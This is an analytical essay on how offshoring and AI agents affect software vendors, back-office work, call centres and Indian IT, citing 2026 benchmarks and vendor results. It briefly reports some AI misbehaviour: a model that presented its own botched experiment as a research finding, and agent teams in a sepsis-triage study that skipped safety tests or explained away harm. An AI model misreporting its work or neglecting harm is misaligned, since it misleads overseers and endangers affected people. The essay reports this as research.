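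Growth in software spending slowed, however, when offshoring began. Spending grew by 16.5 per cent a year in the 1980s, 13.2 per cent in the 1990s and only 3.7 per cent between 2000 and 2010, when Indian back offices were expanding quickly. From 2010 to 2024 it grew by 8.3 per cent a year. The dot-com crash and the financial crisis probably explain much of the slow decade, but some firms may also have hired cheap clerks abroad instead of buying software. Cheaper programmers could also have reduced spending without reducing the amount of software. Adjusted for prices, spending grew by 5.9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2010.

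These figures count against the prediction that firms with access to cheap labour stop buying software, but they do not show that offshoring raised demand for software. Computers and data links became much cheaper and better in the same period, which made both software and distant workers more attractive. Establishing a direct connection requires evidence of what firms did when they moved work abroad.

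### Preparing work to go abroad

In the 1980s airlines flew used ticket stubs to Ireland and India for clerks to process. Once firms kept such records on computers, they no longer had to ship the paper, and much more office work became worth moving abroad.

Dossani and Kenney describe how managers prepared a process for offshoring by breaking it into separate activities, standardising them and putting at least some of them on computers. Firms could then keep the activities that needed face-to-face contact and send the rest abroad, often with a script. Software support staff, for example, worked through a written tree of questions and answers.

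If the furniture maker sent its invoice matching to India, it would have to scan each bill, give the clerk there access to the order and delivery record, write down the 2 per cent tolerance and log every decision for a manager to check. A clerk in the same building can avoid much of this by walking over to the warehouse. The firm would therefore rely more on shared software while paying less for labour.

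An hour of work in India cost $5.20, of which $3.10 was for labour. The other 40 per cent covered all other costs, including computers and data links, compared with 23 per cent in the United States.

Firms also found unnecessary steps when they studied a process closely enough to move it. These steps were easier to drop in a new office, where nobody was used to them. Hammer had described how Ford made similar savings by abolishing its invoices. Preparing to move complex back-office work took up to a year, though a firm could move a simple call centre within a month.

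Firms that moved work offshore often combined several offices. A company with accounts departments in many countries usually had a different procedure in each, and managers could impose a single procedure when they combined them. One large company that brought several order-handling operations together in Bangalore reported cutting its costs by 80 per cent. The median Indian operation in the interviews had 1,000 employees, while American call centres averaged fewer than 400. A program recovers its cost more easily in a larger operation. If labour at a fifth of the price raises a program's break-even volume fivefold, a firm can offset the increase by combining five equal offices under one procedure.

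Cheap labour also produced the data that some software needs. An organisation needs mapping software only once it has a digital map, and workers in India converted paper maps into digital ones by hand. Most organisations could hardly have afforded this work at American wages.

Dossani and Kenney interviewed only firms already doing offshore work, and chose them with help from trade and government bodies. The interviews are evidence of how offshoring came to depend on software, but not of how much extra software firms bought because of it.

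### Firms with more technology buy more work from outside

In *Outsourcing and Offshoring of Business Services*, a statistical study of many firms, Abramovsky and Griffith (2006) found that firms which used information and communication technology more intensively bought more services from other firms and were more likely to buy them abroad. They argue that the technology reduces the cost of moving work outside the firm and of having it done far away. But the correlation could also arise because well-run firms are quicker both to install computers and to find good suppliers.

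Fort (2016), in *Technology and Production Fragmentation*, studied this problem in American factories. The 2007 census of manufacturers asked whether a plant paid another plant, in the same company or outside it, to make parts to its specifications. Fort also had data on whether each plant used electronic networks to coordinate its shipments. Single-plant firms that adopted this technology between 2002 and 2007 became 3.1 percentage points more likely to send out part of their production.

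However, a firm might buy the technology because it has already decided to use outside suppliers. Fort therefore compared industries that differ in how easily they can put a design into a computer file. If the technology works by making instructions easier to send, it should matter more in industries that can put their instructions in a file. A gasket maker told Fort that the cost of passing on a design had fallen from "hundreds of dollars to cents" when computer files replaced faxed drawings and phone calls. A spring maker, whose machines could not use such files, had no comparable savings.

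The plant data fitted this explanation. Networks raised the chance of sending work out by about six percentage points more in semiconductor machinery, where computer-aided design was most common, than in one of the clothing industries, where it was rare. The difference is large, since only 29 per cent of all plants sent any work out.

Most of that work stayed in the country. Some 27 per cent of plants bought mainly from American suppliers and 2 per cent mainly from foreign ones. Among plants that sent work out, networks encouraged buying abroad less in industries whose designs were easiest to put into files. When plants in these industries did buy abroad, networks steered them towards countries with well-educated workers. Fort suggests that firms sending complicated instructions electronically need suppliers skilled enough to use them.

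Software therefore makes work easier to hand over, but the work does not necessarily go to the cheapest worker. India attracted office work partly because it had many educated people who would work for low pay. Fort's evidence covers factory parts, which suppliers have to ship, so distance probably matters more for them than for insurance claims.

### Cheap programmers and software companies

Firms could also hire cheap programmers abroad to write software. During the sell-off of 2026, Immerman and Rodriguez claimed that if customers had been paying for code, these programmers would have ruined the big software companies long ago. The national accounts allow a rough test of this claim. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes separate figures for software that firms write themselves, in *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, and for packaged software, which vendors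 sell to many customers. Most of the rest is software that contractors write for a single client.

| Year | Software investment | Written in-house | Written by contractors | Packaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $45.4 billion | 39% | 31% | 29% |
| 2000 | $156.8 billion | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| 2010 | $226.4 billion | 20% | 44% | 35% |
| 2024 | $693.0 billion | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Vendors of packaged software clearly survived offshoring. Their share hardly changed between 2000 and 2010, then rose to almost half. Between 1990 and 2010, when firms gained access to Indian programmers, the contractors' share rose by 13 percentage points and the in-house share fell by 19, so cheap programmers seem to have competed mainly with firms' own programming departments.

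Vendors could have survived offshoring even if customers had been paying only for code, because a vendor spreads the cost of writing a program over many customers. Suppose an accounting program costs $10 million to write in America and 5,000 firms buy it, so each firm's share of the cost is $2,000. A firm that hired Indian programmers to write an equivalent for $2 million would pay 1,000 times that share.

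The argument is stronger when applied to a rival vendor, which could have hired the same Indian programmers and sold a copy to 5,000 customers for $400 each. Few firms would move their ledger to another system for a one-time saving of $1,600. That reluctance supports Immerman and Rodriguez's view that a customer values much more than the code. However, established vendors also hired programmers in India, so competitors had less of a cost advantage than the example suggests.

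Falling prices are another explanation for the growth of packaged software. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis price index for packaged software (2017 = 100) fell 77 per cent, from 400.7 in 1990 to 91.1 in 2024. Its index for software written in-house was 110.1 in 1990 and had fallen only about 18 per cent by 2023. Packages became much cheaper relative to in-house programs, which gave firms good reason to buy more of them, whatever they thought of the know-how built into them.

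The offshoring years are also a limited guide to how AI will affect software vendors, because nothing after 1990 brought the cost of a firm's own program close to its share of a vendor's cost. In the example, Indian programmers cut the cost of writing the program by 80 per cent. If an AI agent could write and maintain an equivalent for $2,000, that would match each customer's share of the vendor's cost, and a firm could have its own version for no more than it pays now.

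### Call centres since the arrival of AI agents

Call-centre staff abroad do scripted work on shared systems, the kind that should be easiest to hand to an AI agent. Yet call-centre employment in the Philippines, the largest employer in the industry, rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, takes these figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. In September 2025 Marc Benioff said that Salesforce had cut 4,000 customer-service jobs because, with AI, "I need less heads". Philippine call centres added that many jobs about every two weeks, on average, between 2016 and 2025.

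Slok attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. If AI makes each call cheaper, firms may support more customers through more channels, and so need more staff. He adds that if AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, it would show up first in India and the Philippines, where unemployment has fallen since 2021.

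The unemployment figures are weak evidence, because 2021 was a pandemic year and both countries would have recovered without AI. The employment figures are better evidence, but they stop at the end of 2025 and mostly cover the period before AI agents could handle calls. They would also rise if American firms were moving more calls abroad. Filipino call-centre workers earn between about $243 and $1,948 a month, while Americans earn $2,866 on average.

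AI may also make foreign workers easier to employ. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that countries can trade labour more easily once language is less of a barrier. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. If Harrington is right, AI could increase offshoring for some years before AI agents are good enough to replace call-centre workers.

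### Do India's software exports depend on cheap programmers?

Indian companies exported $204.7 billion of software services, including programming and back-office work, in the year to March 2025, 7.3 per cent more than a year earlier, according to FinTech BizNews' *Exports Of Software Services By Indian Companies Up By 7.3%* (2025). American customers accounted for 52.9 per cent, or about $108 billion, by the Reserve Bank of India's count. If these exports depend mainly on low wages, cheap coding agents threaten them. The CitriniResearch memo of February 2026 predicted this, and in its scenario, ThePrint's *India IT sector* reports, customers cancel contracts with Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro at a growing rate through 2027.

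Indian technology shares lost about $10 billion on 24 February and more than $68 billion over the month. Manish Singh replied in *AI's deflationary impact on India's IT industry*, published in his India Dispatch, that software exports had not fallen in 24 years and that AI would probably take years to have its full effect. He considers the idea that the industry depends on cheap labour about 15 years out of date. He cites HSBC estimates that maintaining custom applications provides about 35 per cent of a typical Indian firm's revenue, and that AI will reduce the industry's revenue by 14 to 16 per cent, not counting any new work. Slashdot summarises his argument in *The AI Case Against Indian IT Ignores What Indian IT Actually Does*.

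If the whole loss came at once, the industry would need a little over two years to recover at its latest growth rate. That would be painful, but much less severe than the collapse in the memo. However, HSBC's figure is a forecast that depends on how good coding agents become.

India's software industry has moved beyond simple coding. *Service Provision for the Global Economy* reports that in the early 2000s most observers thought Indian software firms had low skills and little prospect of better work, and it describes teams in India designing computer chips. But skilled engineers can also be paid little for their skill, and customers may have chosen them for both reasons, which cannot be separated using export records.

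Maintenance is a better defence, because the people who look after a bank's old programs learn things about the bank that nobody has written down. But a coding agent can do this work more easily as it gets better at reading old programs. Singh also argues that large firms need systems that give the same result every time, but a Slashdot reader pointed out that a model can write an ordinary program that does this.

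Some customers have already replaced offshore programmers with AI. Patrick Husting, a developer who had hired programmers abroad for 15 years, told LeadDev's *Is “agent-shoring” the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) that AI coding tools had removed the need for them. When a programmer he had worked with for ten years asked about new projects, he had none to offer. Husting had also used an AI agent to rewrite part of his app for horse riders, a job he would otherwise have put off for years because the app earned too little to pay somebody abroad.

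Lauren Thomas, an economist at the employment platform Deel, found that the number of software jobs was still growing while the share that American and British firms filled abroad was flat or falling. These firms were a little more likely than before to look abroad for AI specialists. The head of Reprise, a company that makes software for sales demonstrations, hired a team in Ukraine and Poland because its members had built AI systems before.

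American spending on software has kept rising. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis puts it at an annual rate of $781.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. Adjusted for prices, software investment in the first quarter of 2026, when the sell-off took place, was 13.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the bureau's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*. The totals do not separate AI products from accounting systems, so firms may be spending more on AI products and less on accounting systems.

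## Whether AI agents can run a whole process

Forecasts for call centres and Indian programmers, and the view that AI will replace whole processes, depend on how much work AI agents will soon do without supervision. To run the furniture maker's payments, an agent would need the know-how that the clerk never wrote down, such as the fact that one supplier replaces leaking drums if someone rings before Friday. It would also have to get a long series of steps right on nearly every bill, and it could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

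### Know-how that nobody wrote down

In the conference slides *Transformative AI and Firms*, Talamàs (2026) groups older business software with traditional robots because both can do only work that people can codify. He puts AI in a separate class because it can also do work that nobody can fully specify. He calls what AI learns "machine tacit knowledge", which machines can use but people cannot read as instructions.

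Unwritten knowledge is scarce because only certain people have it, and they have limited time and find it hard to pass on. A model that had learned it could apply it in thousands of places at once. With enough photographs of drums that the warehouse had accepted and rejected, a model could probably learn to tell a dented drum from a ruined one without anyone putting the difference into words. AI can learn things that people cannot specify, but it can learn what one firm knows only if the firm's work leaves some record, such as these photographs.

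In *AI Will Transform Business, Not Just Jobs*, Coyle (2026) describes a London Underground maintenance engineer who had realised that carriages on the Victoria line needed extra grease on their wheels because the track is unusually curved. When the engineer retired, this knowledge was lost and the trains began to break down more often. Coyle thinks AI may be able to capture such knowledge from what workers repeatedly do. In this case it would have needed maintenance records showing how much grease the engineer used and on which trains. The rule is simple enough that the Underground could also have kept it by asking the right question before the engineer retired.

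Customer support provides better evidence, because the work leaves a full record. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that gave more than 5,000 support workers an AI assistant that had learned from the conversations of successful ones. Productivity rose by 15 per cent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. Some of what the good workers knew had evidently reached the others without anyone turning it into rules. But people still dealt with the customers, so the study does not show that the assistant could have done the job alone.

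Most office work leaves a less complete record. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that firms using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface had it complete the task, instead of working on it with Claude, in 77 per cent of cases. The figure for conversations in the Claude app was about half. For complex work, though, the report found that success depended on giving the model the right context. Some firms may first have to modernise their data and collect information from their staff, which is expensive. Models have improved greatly since that study, but they still can't use information they have no access to, such as a delivery note kept only on paper in the warehouse.

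Giving an agent more information helps only if it can tell which parts matter. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents met 76.7 per cent of the criteria when they worked with materials that experts had selected for each task, but 68.0 per cent when they worked with everything the employee could see.

Connecting the agent to the firm's system of record does not solve this either. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026) notes that the technical description of SAP's software lists what data exists but not the order in which a business uses it. An agent can learn from it that purchase orders, goods receipts and invoices exist, but not that the warehouse should post the receipt before anyone enters the invoice. Process diagrams give the order of the tasks but leave out the data each task uses. Even if software stores how a firm works, an agent may not be able to get that knowledge from the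 software.

An agent can also ask people, as Claude did when it interviewed the HR manager in Hong Kong. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests this skill by having an AI build a tool that flags supplier invoices for a person to review. The test omits the rule for flagging, and its sample data lacks several kinds of fault, so the AI has to get the rule from the person who wants the tool. The finished tool reviews 60 new invoices. Its score is based 30 per cent on correct decisions to flag or pass an invoice, 30 per cent on the share of faulty invoices caught, and 40 per cent on naming and explaining the faults.

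Real staff may prefer not to share what they know. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals deal with simulated problems, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager. A language model extracted the know-how from their work, and they decided whether to let others reuse it. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that human professionals would reuse it and told the rest that AI systems would. Those in the AI group were less likely to agree, and when they did, they shared their conversations less often than their finished work or their reasoning. Their worries included losing control and being replaced, and they expected credit and continued control to make them more willing to share.

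The participants had little at stake, and an employer that already logs its staff's messages may not need to ask. Ekelhart and colleagues describe how a support worker might replace an AI's poor reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The correction is logged, a quality team turns it into a model answer, and developers use it to train the next assistant. The worker can withhold this know-how only by not correcting the AI, which makes their job harder.

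Deliberate secrecy is probably the smaller obstacle. *Hivemind* (2026) argues that most tacit know-how goes unshared because people are too busy to explain it or seldom talk informally with colleagues. Software that records work as it happens would save them time, but recording also makes workers wary. How much an agent can learn depends largely on how much of the work already happens on screen. Much of invoice handling does, except the phone calls and the judgements made in the warehouse.

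### Fifty steps in a row

An agent with all the know-how it needs can still make mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result, a process of n steps succeeds with probability p^n, the same multiplication as in Kremer's O-ring theory. At 99 per cent a step, a 50-step process succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds about 95 per cent of the time.

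People with the same error rates would do no better. Offices cope because they check the work, with measures such as the three-way match and the bank reconciliation. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, a check after each step catches nine mistakes in ten, and the agent redoes the step once when the check finds a mistake. The check misses a mistake in 0.01 × 0.1 of steps, and the agent gets the step wrong twice in 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 of them. The total is about 0.0011, so a process of 50 steps succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. The check helps about as much as cutting the agent's error rate to a tenth.

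| Accuracy per step | 50 steps, no checks | 50 steps, each checked and redone once if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 69.5% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 94.7% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

Redesigning the process also helps. If dropping invoices and signatures cut the process from 50 steps to 20, an unchecked agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would finish it correctly 82 per cent of the time. People who expect agents to take over whole processes therefore have a good answer to the objection that errors compound across steps, provided that the deleted steps were not the checks.

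A retry helps only if the agent does not repeat the mistake. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistent models are on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Those five averaged 86 per cent when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent.

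The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these are not everyday error rates. People working alone without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. If their mistakes fell at random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time (0.908^16 = 0.21), although the researchers did not test people repeatedly.

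For a business process, the pattern of a model's mistakes matters more than its score. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its mistakes were random, it would have been right on all 16 tries for only 70 per cent of questions. The actual figure was 92.4 per cent, because the mistakes clustered on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, so retrying would not have helped. If half of the mistakes in the 50-step process were of this kind, retries would raise its success rate from 60 to only 78 per cent, even with a check that caught every mistake. In the other 22 per cent of cases, a person or a program would have to do at least one step.

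About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, for instance by miscounting objects. This is a concern for agents that read scanned bills or click through screens, but less so for an agent that queries a database.

A firm might ask a second model to check the first. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes a test of how well models followed company policies. When models from two different developers failed the same task, they made at least one identical mistake 71 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 30 per cent. This figure covers only tasks that both models failed, so a second model may still catch many mistakes, but it would miss those that both make. A program that applies the three-way match fails in different ways from a language model, which is a reason to keep ordinary software in a process that agents run.

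### When several agents share the work

A firm could also give different steps to different agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient.

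The researchers had made the goals impossible to meet together. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching cases. With the model Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with the older Sonnet 4.6. Better models did not consistently have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

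Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely than a single agent to test whether the finished system was safe. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

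A payment process could go wrong in the same way. One agent might match the bill correctly and another pay it on time, while neither checked why the supplier's bank details had changed the day before. The remedy conflicts with the rule of separating duties, so a firm would do better to let the responsible agent stop any payment but not make one. The experiment deliberately gave agents conflicting goals and used models that Anthropic has since surpassed, so it shows what can go wrong in a team but not how often it would happen in an accounts office today.

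### Tests of real office work

In October, the research institute Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

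In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because a manager who read only the report would have been misled.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in November and found that none met the standard for employees.

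Epoch's tasks involve more judgement than most office work, and the models did better where the task was clearly defined. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will keep showing that AI falls short, so the 65 per cent figure leaves out this progress.

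In December, EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reported results for 18 models that had to work simulated nine-hour days under a company's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, while 13 other models completed fewer than 20 per cent.

If a day consisted of 50 steps and any mistake spoiled it, these results would mean that Fable 5.2 gets about 99.3 per cent of steps right, and that a model completing 20 per cent of the days gets about 96.8 per cent right. A small difference in accuracy per step therefore makes a large difference in days completed. To finish 95 per cent of the days, Fable 5.2 would have to cut its mistakes to about a seventh. Agents can therefore remain unfit to work alone through years of steady improvement in accuracy per step, and then become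 fit within a generation or two of models.

Partial scores hide the same effect, because a model can meet most of a task's requirements without completing the task. Rox, which sells AI for sales teams, tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026), most leading models scored 85 to 91 per cent on average but completed only about 30 per cent of the tasks in full. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 88 per cent of the time would produce a similar result, meeting all ten 28 per cent of the time. On the tasks closest to back-office work, which Rox calls revenue operations, completion was close to zero.

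Agents do much better on shorter jobs. *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) reports a July test in which two models were connected to live accounts in 17 business applications, including Salesforce and Gmail. Fable 5 completed all 47 tasks, and GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, completed 45. Gjorgjievski ran the test for Composio, which sells connections between agents and applications and so benefits from good results.

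Scores on other tests have also been rising fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of working with a computer, and took about 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. The Remote Labor Index tests whole freelance projects, from architecture to video, and counts those that human judges rate at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when the index was launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. Newer models have since replaced Fable 5, and few offices buy the kind of design work the index covers, so it is a better guide to the pace of change than to what an accounts office could hand over now.

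An agent can do every listed task correctly and still miss something important that nobody listed. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test built on 50 simulated tax cases, a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent found that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not warn her that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, three years after she moved out. A good adviser would have mentioned this unprompted, and a firm that replaces a job with a list of tasks may not notice that the warning is missing.

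### What a fair test would be

People who expect AI to replace whole processes say that a firm can rebuild a process around agents and get results at least as good for less money. A fair test of this in bill payment would let the firm redesign the process first, then divide real bills at random between the new process and its present clerks and software. Both would run long enough to include the year-end, a change of policy and some attempted fraud. The firm would then compare wrong payments, late payments and total cost, including every hour that people spent checking the agents' work or taking over when they failed.

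*AGIBenchmark* (2026) comes closest in content. One of its tasks gives an agent six supplier invoices to match line by line with orders and goods receipts. The agent must post only the invoices that match completely and report every discrepancy. While it works, a correction to one receipt shows that some units were rejected, like the leaking drums, so an invoice that had matched no longer does. In a harder version, the system returns "submitted" after the first posting, and the agent has to check the ledger to see whether it went through. The agent passes only if the ledger ends up with the right invoices and no others, and the report is exactly right.

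*AutoBuddy* (2026) also checks the final state of the records in its business tasks, and its agents must work out for themselves what needs doing. These tasks are much harder than answering questions about the records, which agents already do well. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), an agent built into Microsoft's Dynamics 365 accounting software answered questions about payments and overdue invoices accurately because it read the answers from the system of record, but someone still has to deal with the invoices.

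People are hard to reproduce in a test. *CoworkerBench* (2026) puts an agent in the role of a financial analyst who owes the finance chief board slides by 4 p.m. At 9.45 a.m. a colleague presses for an early answer, and an agent that replies "Most likely yes" fails one of the checks, rightly, for giving way to pressure. But in such simulations another model or a script plays the colleague, and neither has a real interest in the outcome, as a supplier in a dispute would.

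The system at Microsoft that handles cloud-network faults comes closer to a fair test in length and realism, but it had no comparison group.

A firm also needs enough cases to test the agents. To be 95 per cent confident that they pay fewer than one bill in 1,000 wrongly, it has to see about 3,000 payments in a row without a mistake. The furniture maker gets 20,000 bills a year. If it sent half of them to agents, had someone check each payment and found no mistakes, it would reach 3,000 in about four months.

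## What firms have bought, replaced and redesigned since 2025

Firms decide at each renewal whether to keep their business software. Large customers usually sign for several years, so these decisions show up slowly in vendors' accounts. If all of a vendor's customers had three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, and all decided at the start of February 2026 to leave, only a quarter would have been free to go by the end of October. Rising revenue in late 2026 can therefore rule out a sudden mass departure, but not a gradual one.

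### What the large vendors reported

| | Salesforce | Workday | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | 31 October | 31 October | 30 September |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion, up 13% | $2.7 billion, up 11.2% | $4.1 billion, up 20.5% |
| Contracted for the next 12 months | $33.6 billion, up 14% | $9.2 billion, up 12.3% | $13.65 billion, up 20.5% |
| Forecast for the following quarter | Revenue up 8–10% | Subscription revenue up 10% | 12-month contracted revenue up 18.5% |

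Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow were not shrinking. The Salesforce figures come from Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) and a Chinese financial report, 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026). Workday's come from Riley's *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat* (2026), and ServiceNow's come from 24/7 Wall St. and TMTPost.

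Some of the growth came from acquisitions. Salesforce's revenue included $470 million from Informatica, a data-management company it finished buying in November 2025. Without Informatica, revenue grew by about 8 per cent. The forecast of 8 to 10 per cent is therefore less of a slowdown than it looks, since the quarter it will be compared with already includes most of Informatica's contribution. ServiceNow's 20.5 per cent probably also overstates the growth of its existing business, because it bought a security company.

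Ehsan (2026) reports in *Workday's AI Sales Tripled and Workday Stock Still Fell 7%* that some customers' early renewals also raised Workday's total for the quarter, leaving fewer contracts to book in the next. Zane Rowe, the finance chief, had expected the 12-month figure to grow by 11 to 12 per cent before those renewals, and expects 10 to 11 per cent next quarter.

Longer-term contracts are more revealing, because a customer who doubts that it will need a product in 2029 can still sign for 2027. Workday's total contracted subscription revenue rose by only 6.1 per cent, to $27.5 billion, and the part due after more than a year rose by about 3 per cent. Salesforce's total rose by 10 per cent, to $65.3 billion, and the part due after more than a year rose by roughly 6 per cent. Customers may be signing for shorter periods to keep their options open, or few big contracts may have come up for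 renewal in that quarter. One year's change at two companies is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Retention figures would be a better guide, but vendors publish them less often. Gross revenue retention is the share of subscription revenue that a vendor keeps from its customers of a year earlier, after cancellations and cuts and excluding any increases. SaaStr, a blog for people who run software companies, put Workday's at 98 per cent when Workday had about 11,000 customers paying an average of $820,000 a year. The blog's author had watched Adobe take years to install Workday and thought that moving off it would take about five years.

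That figure dates from before the sell-off, and it makes the vendor's retention look a little better than it is. If contracts last three years, only a third of the revenue comes up for renewal each year, so a 2 per cent loss overall means the vendor lost about 6 per cent of the revenue up for renewal. This is still very low. But retention was high under the old conditions mostly because switching was hard, and coding agents may make it somewhat easier.

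Forrester expects worldwide spending on rented software to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to $576 billion in 2029, or about 16 per cent a year. If that is right, Workday and Salesforce are growing more slowly than their market and losing share to other sellers. But the forecast may be too high.

### Selling agents to people who already have the software

Software vendors have responded to the fear of AI by selling it. Workday's annual recurring revenue from AI products passed $750 million in the autumn, up more than 130 per cent in a year. About 30 per cent of its customers license at least one such product, up from 12 per cent a year earlier. If all of this revenue counts as subscriptions, AI products supplied more than a third of Workday's subscription growth, and revenue from its other subscriptions grew by about 8 per cent. Some of the AI revenue may have come with companies Workday acquired,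 and some customers may have paid for AI with money they would otherwise have spent on Workday's older products.

Adoption counts also need care because they can include free use. LeMagIT's *Workday : de l'IA gratuite, en attendant qu'elle paie* (2026) reports that Workday has made part of its AI free to encourage customers to use its agents and plans to charge more from next year, though it has not made the prices clear. Until customers have to pay, their use of the free part won't show how much they value it.

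Workday sizes its contracts to the number of people its customers employ, so its revenue depends unusually closely on how many jobs those customers keep. Subscriptions should bring in almost $10 billion this financial year. If every customer cut its staff by 10 per cent and its contract shrank in proportion, Workday would lose about $1 billion a year, more than its AI products now earn. Workday cut about 2.5 per cent of its own workforce in the autumn, mostly in product and technology. Gerrit Kazmaier, its president of product and technology, said of the company's staffing, "I think we need to reallocate heads". Ehsan points out that customers can reach the same conclusion about their own staff.

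Salesforce published revenue for Agentforce, its AI agent product, for four quarters and then stopped. Its December results instead gave the number of tasks its agents had completed, 7.2 billion compared with 4 billion in the previous quarter, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026). Salesforce defines what counts as a task, and had recalibrated the earlier number.

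The change matters more because of how Salesforce charges. Fortune (2026) reported in February that vendors were moving away from per-user pricing. ServiceNow was charging for some agents by consumption or by the value they produce, and Microsoft had added a consumption charge to its tool for building agents. Salesforce offered large customers unlimited use of Agentforce for a fixed price. Under a licence like that, tasks can rise by 80 per cent in a quarter without the customer paying more, while Salesforce pays for the extra computing. The number of tasks is therefore decent evidence that customers use the agents, but almost no evidence of what the agents are worth to Salesforce.

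The best-known argument that investors had panicked for nothing relied partly on the revenue figure that Salesforce later dropped. In *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, an August commentary in Fortune, Henriques (2026), writing with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian, reported that Agentforce's annual recurring revenue had grown from $100 million to $1.5 billion within a year and a half of the product's launch. They think the sceptics had the economics backwards, because as AI models become interchangeable, the scarce thing is the record of a firm's customers that every agent has to work from. They quote analysts at the bank Wells Fargo, who wrote that a "lower cost of intelligence increases value of incumbent data".

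This is a good argument that the records will last, but a weaker one that Salesforce's profits will, because the data belong to the customers, who may find them easier to move as agents improve. The commentary also noted that sceptics had predicted the death of software companies early in the year, but by August mostly predicted that vendors would spend more to win customers and have less power over prices. Henriques and the co-authors reject this milder forecast too. But Agentforce's $1.5 billion was about 3 per cent of Salesforce's annual revenue, and its rapid growth from a small base doesn't show what the company can charge for the other 97 per cent. What customers pay at renewal would settle whether Salesforce is losing power over prices.

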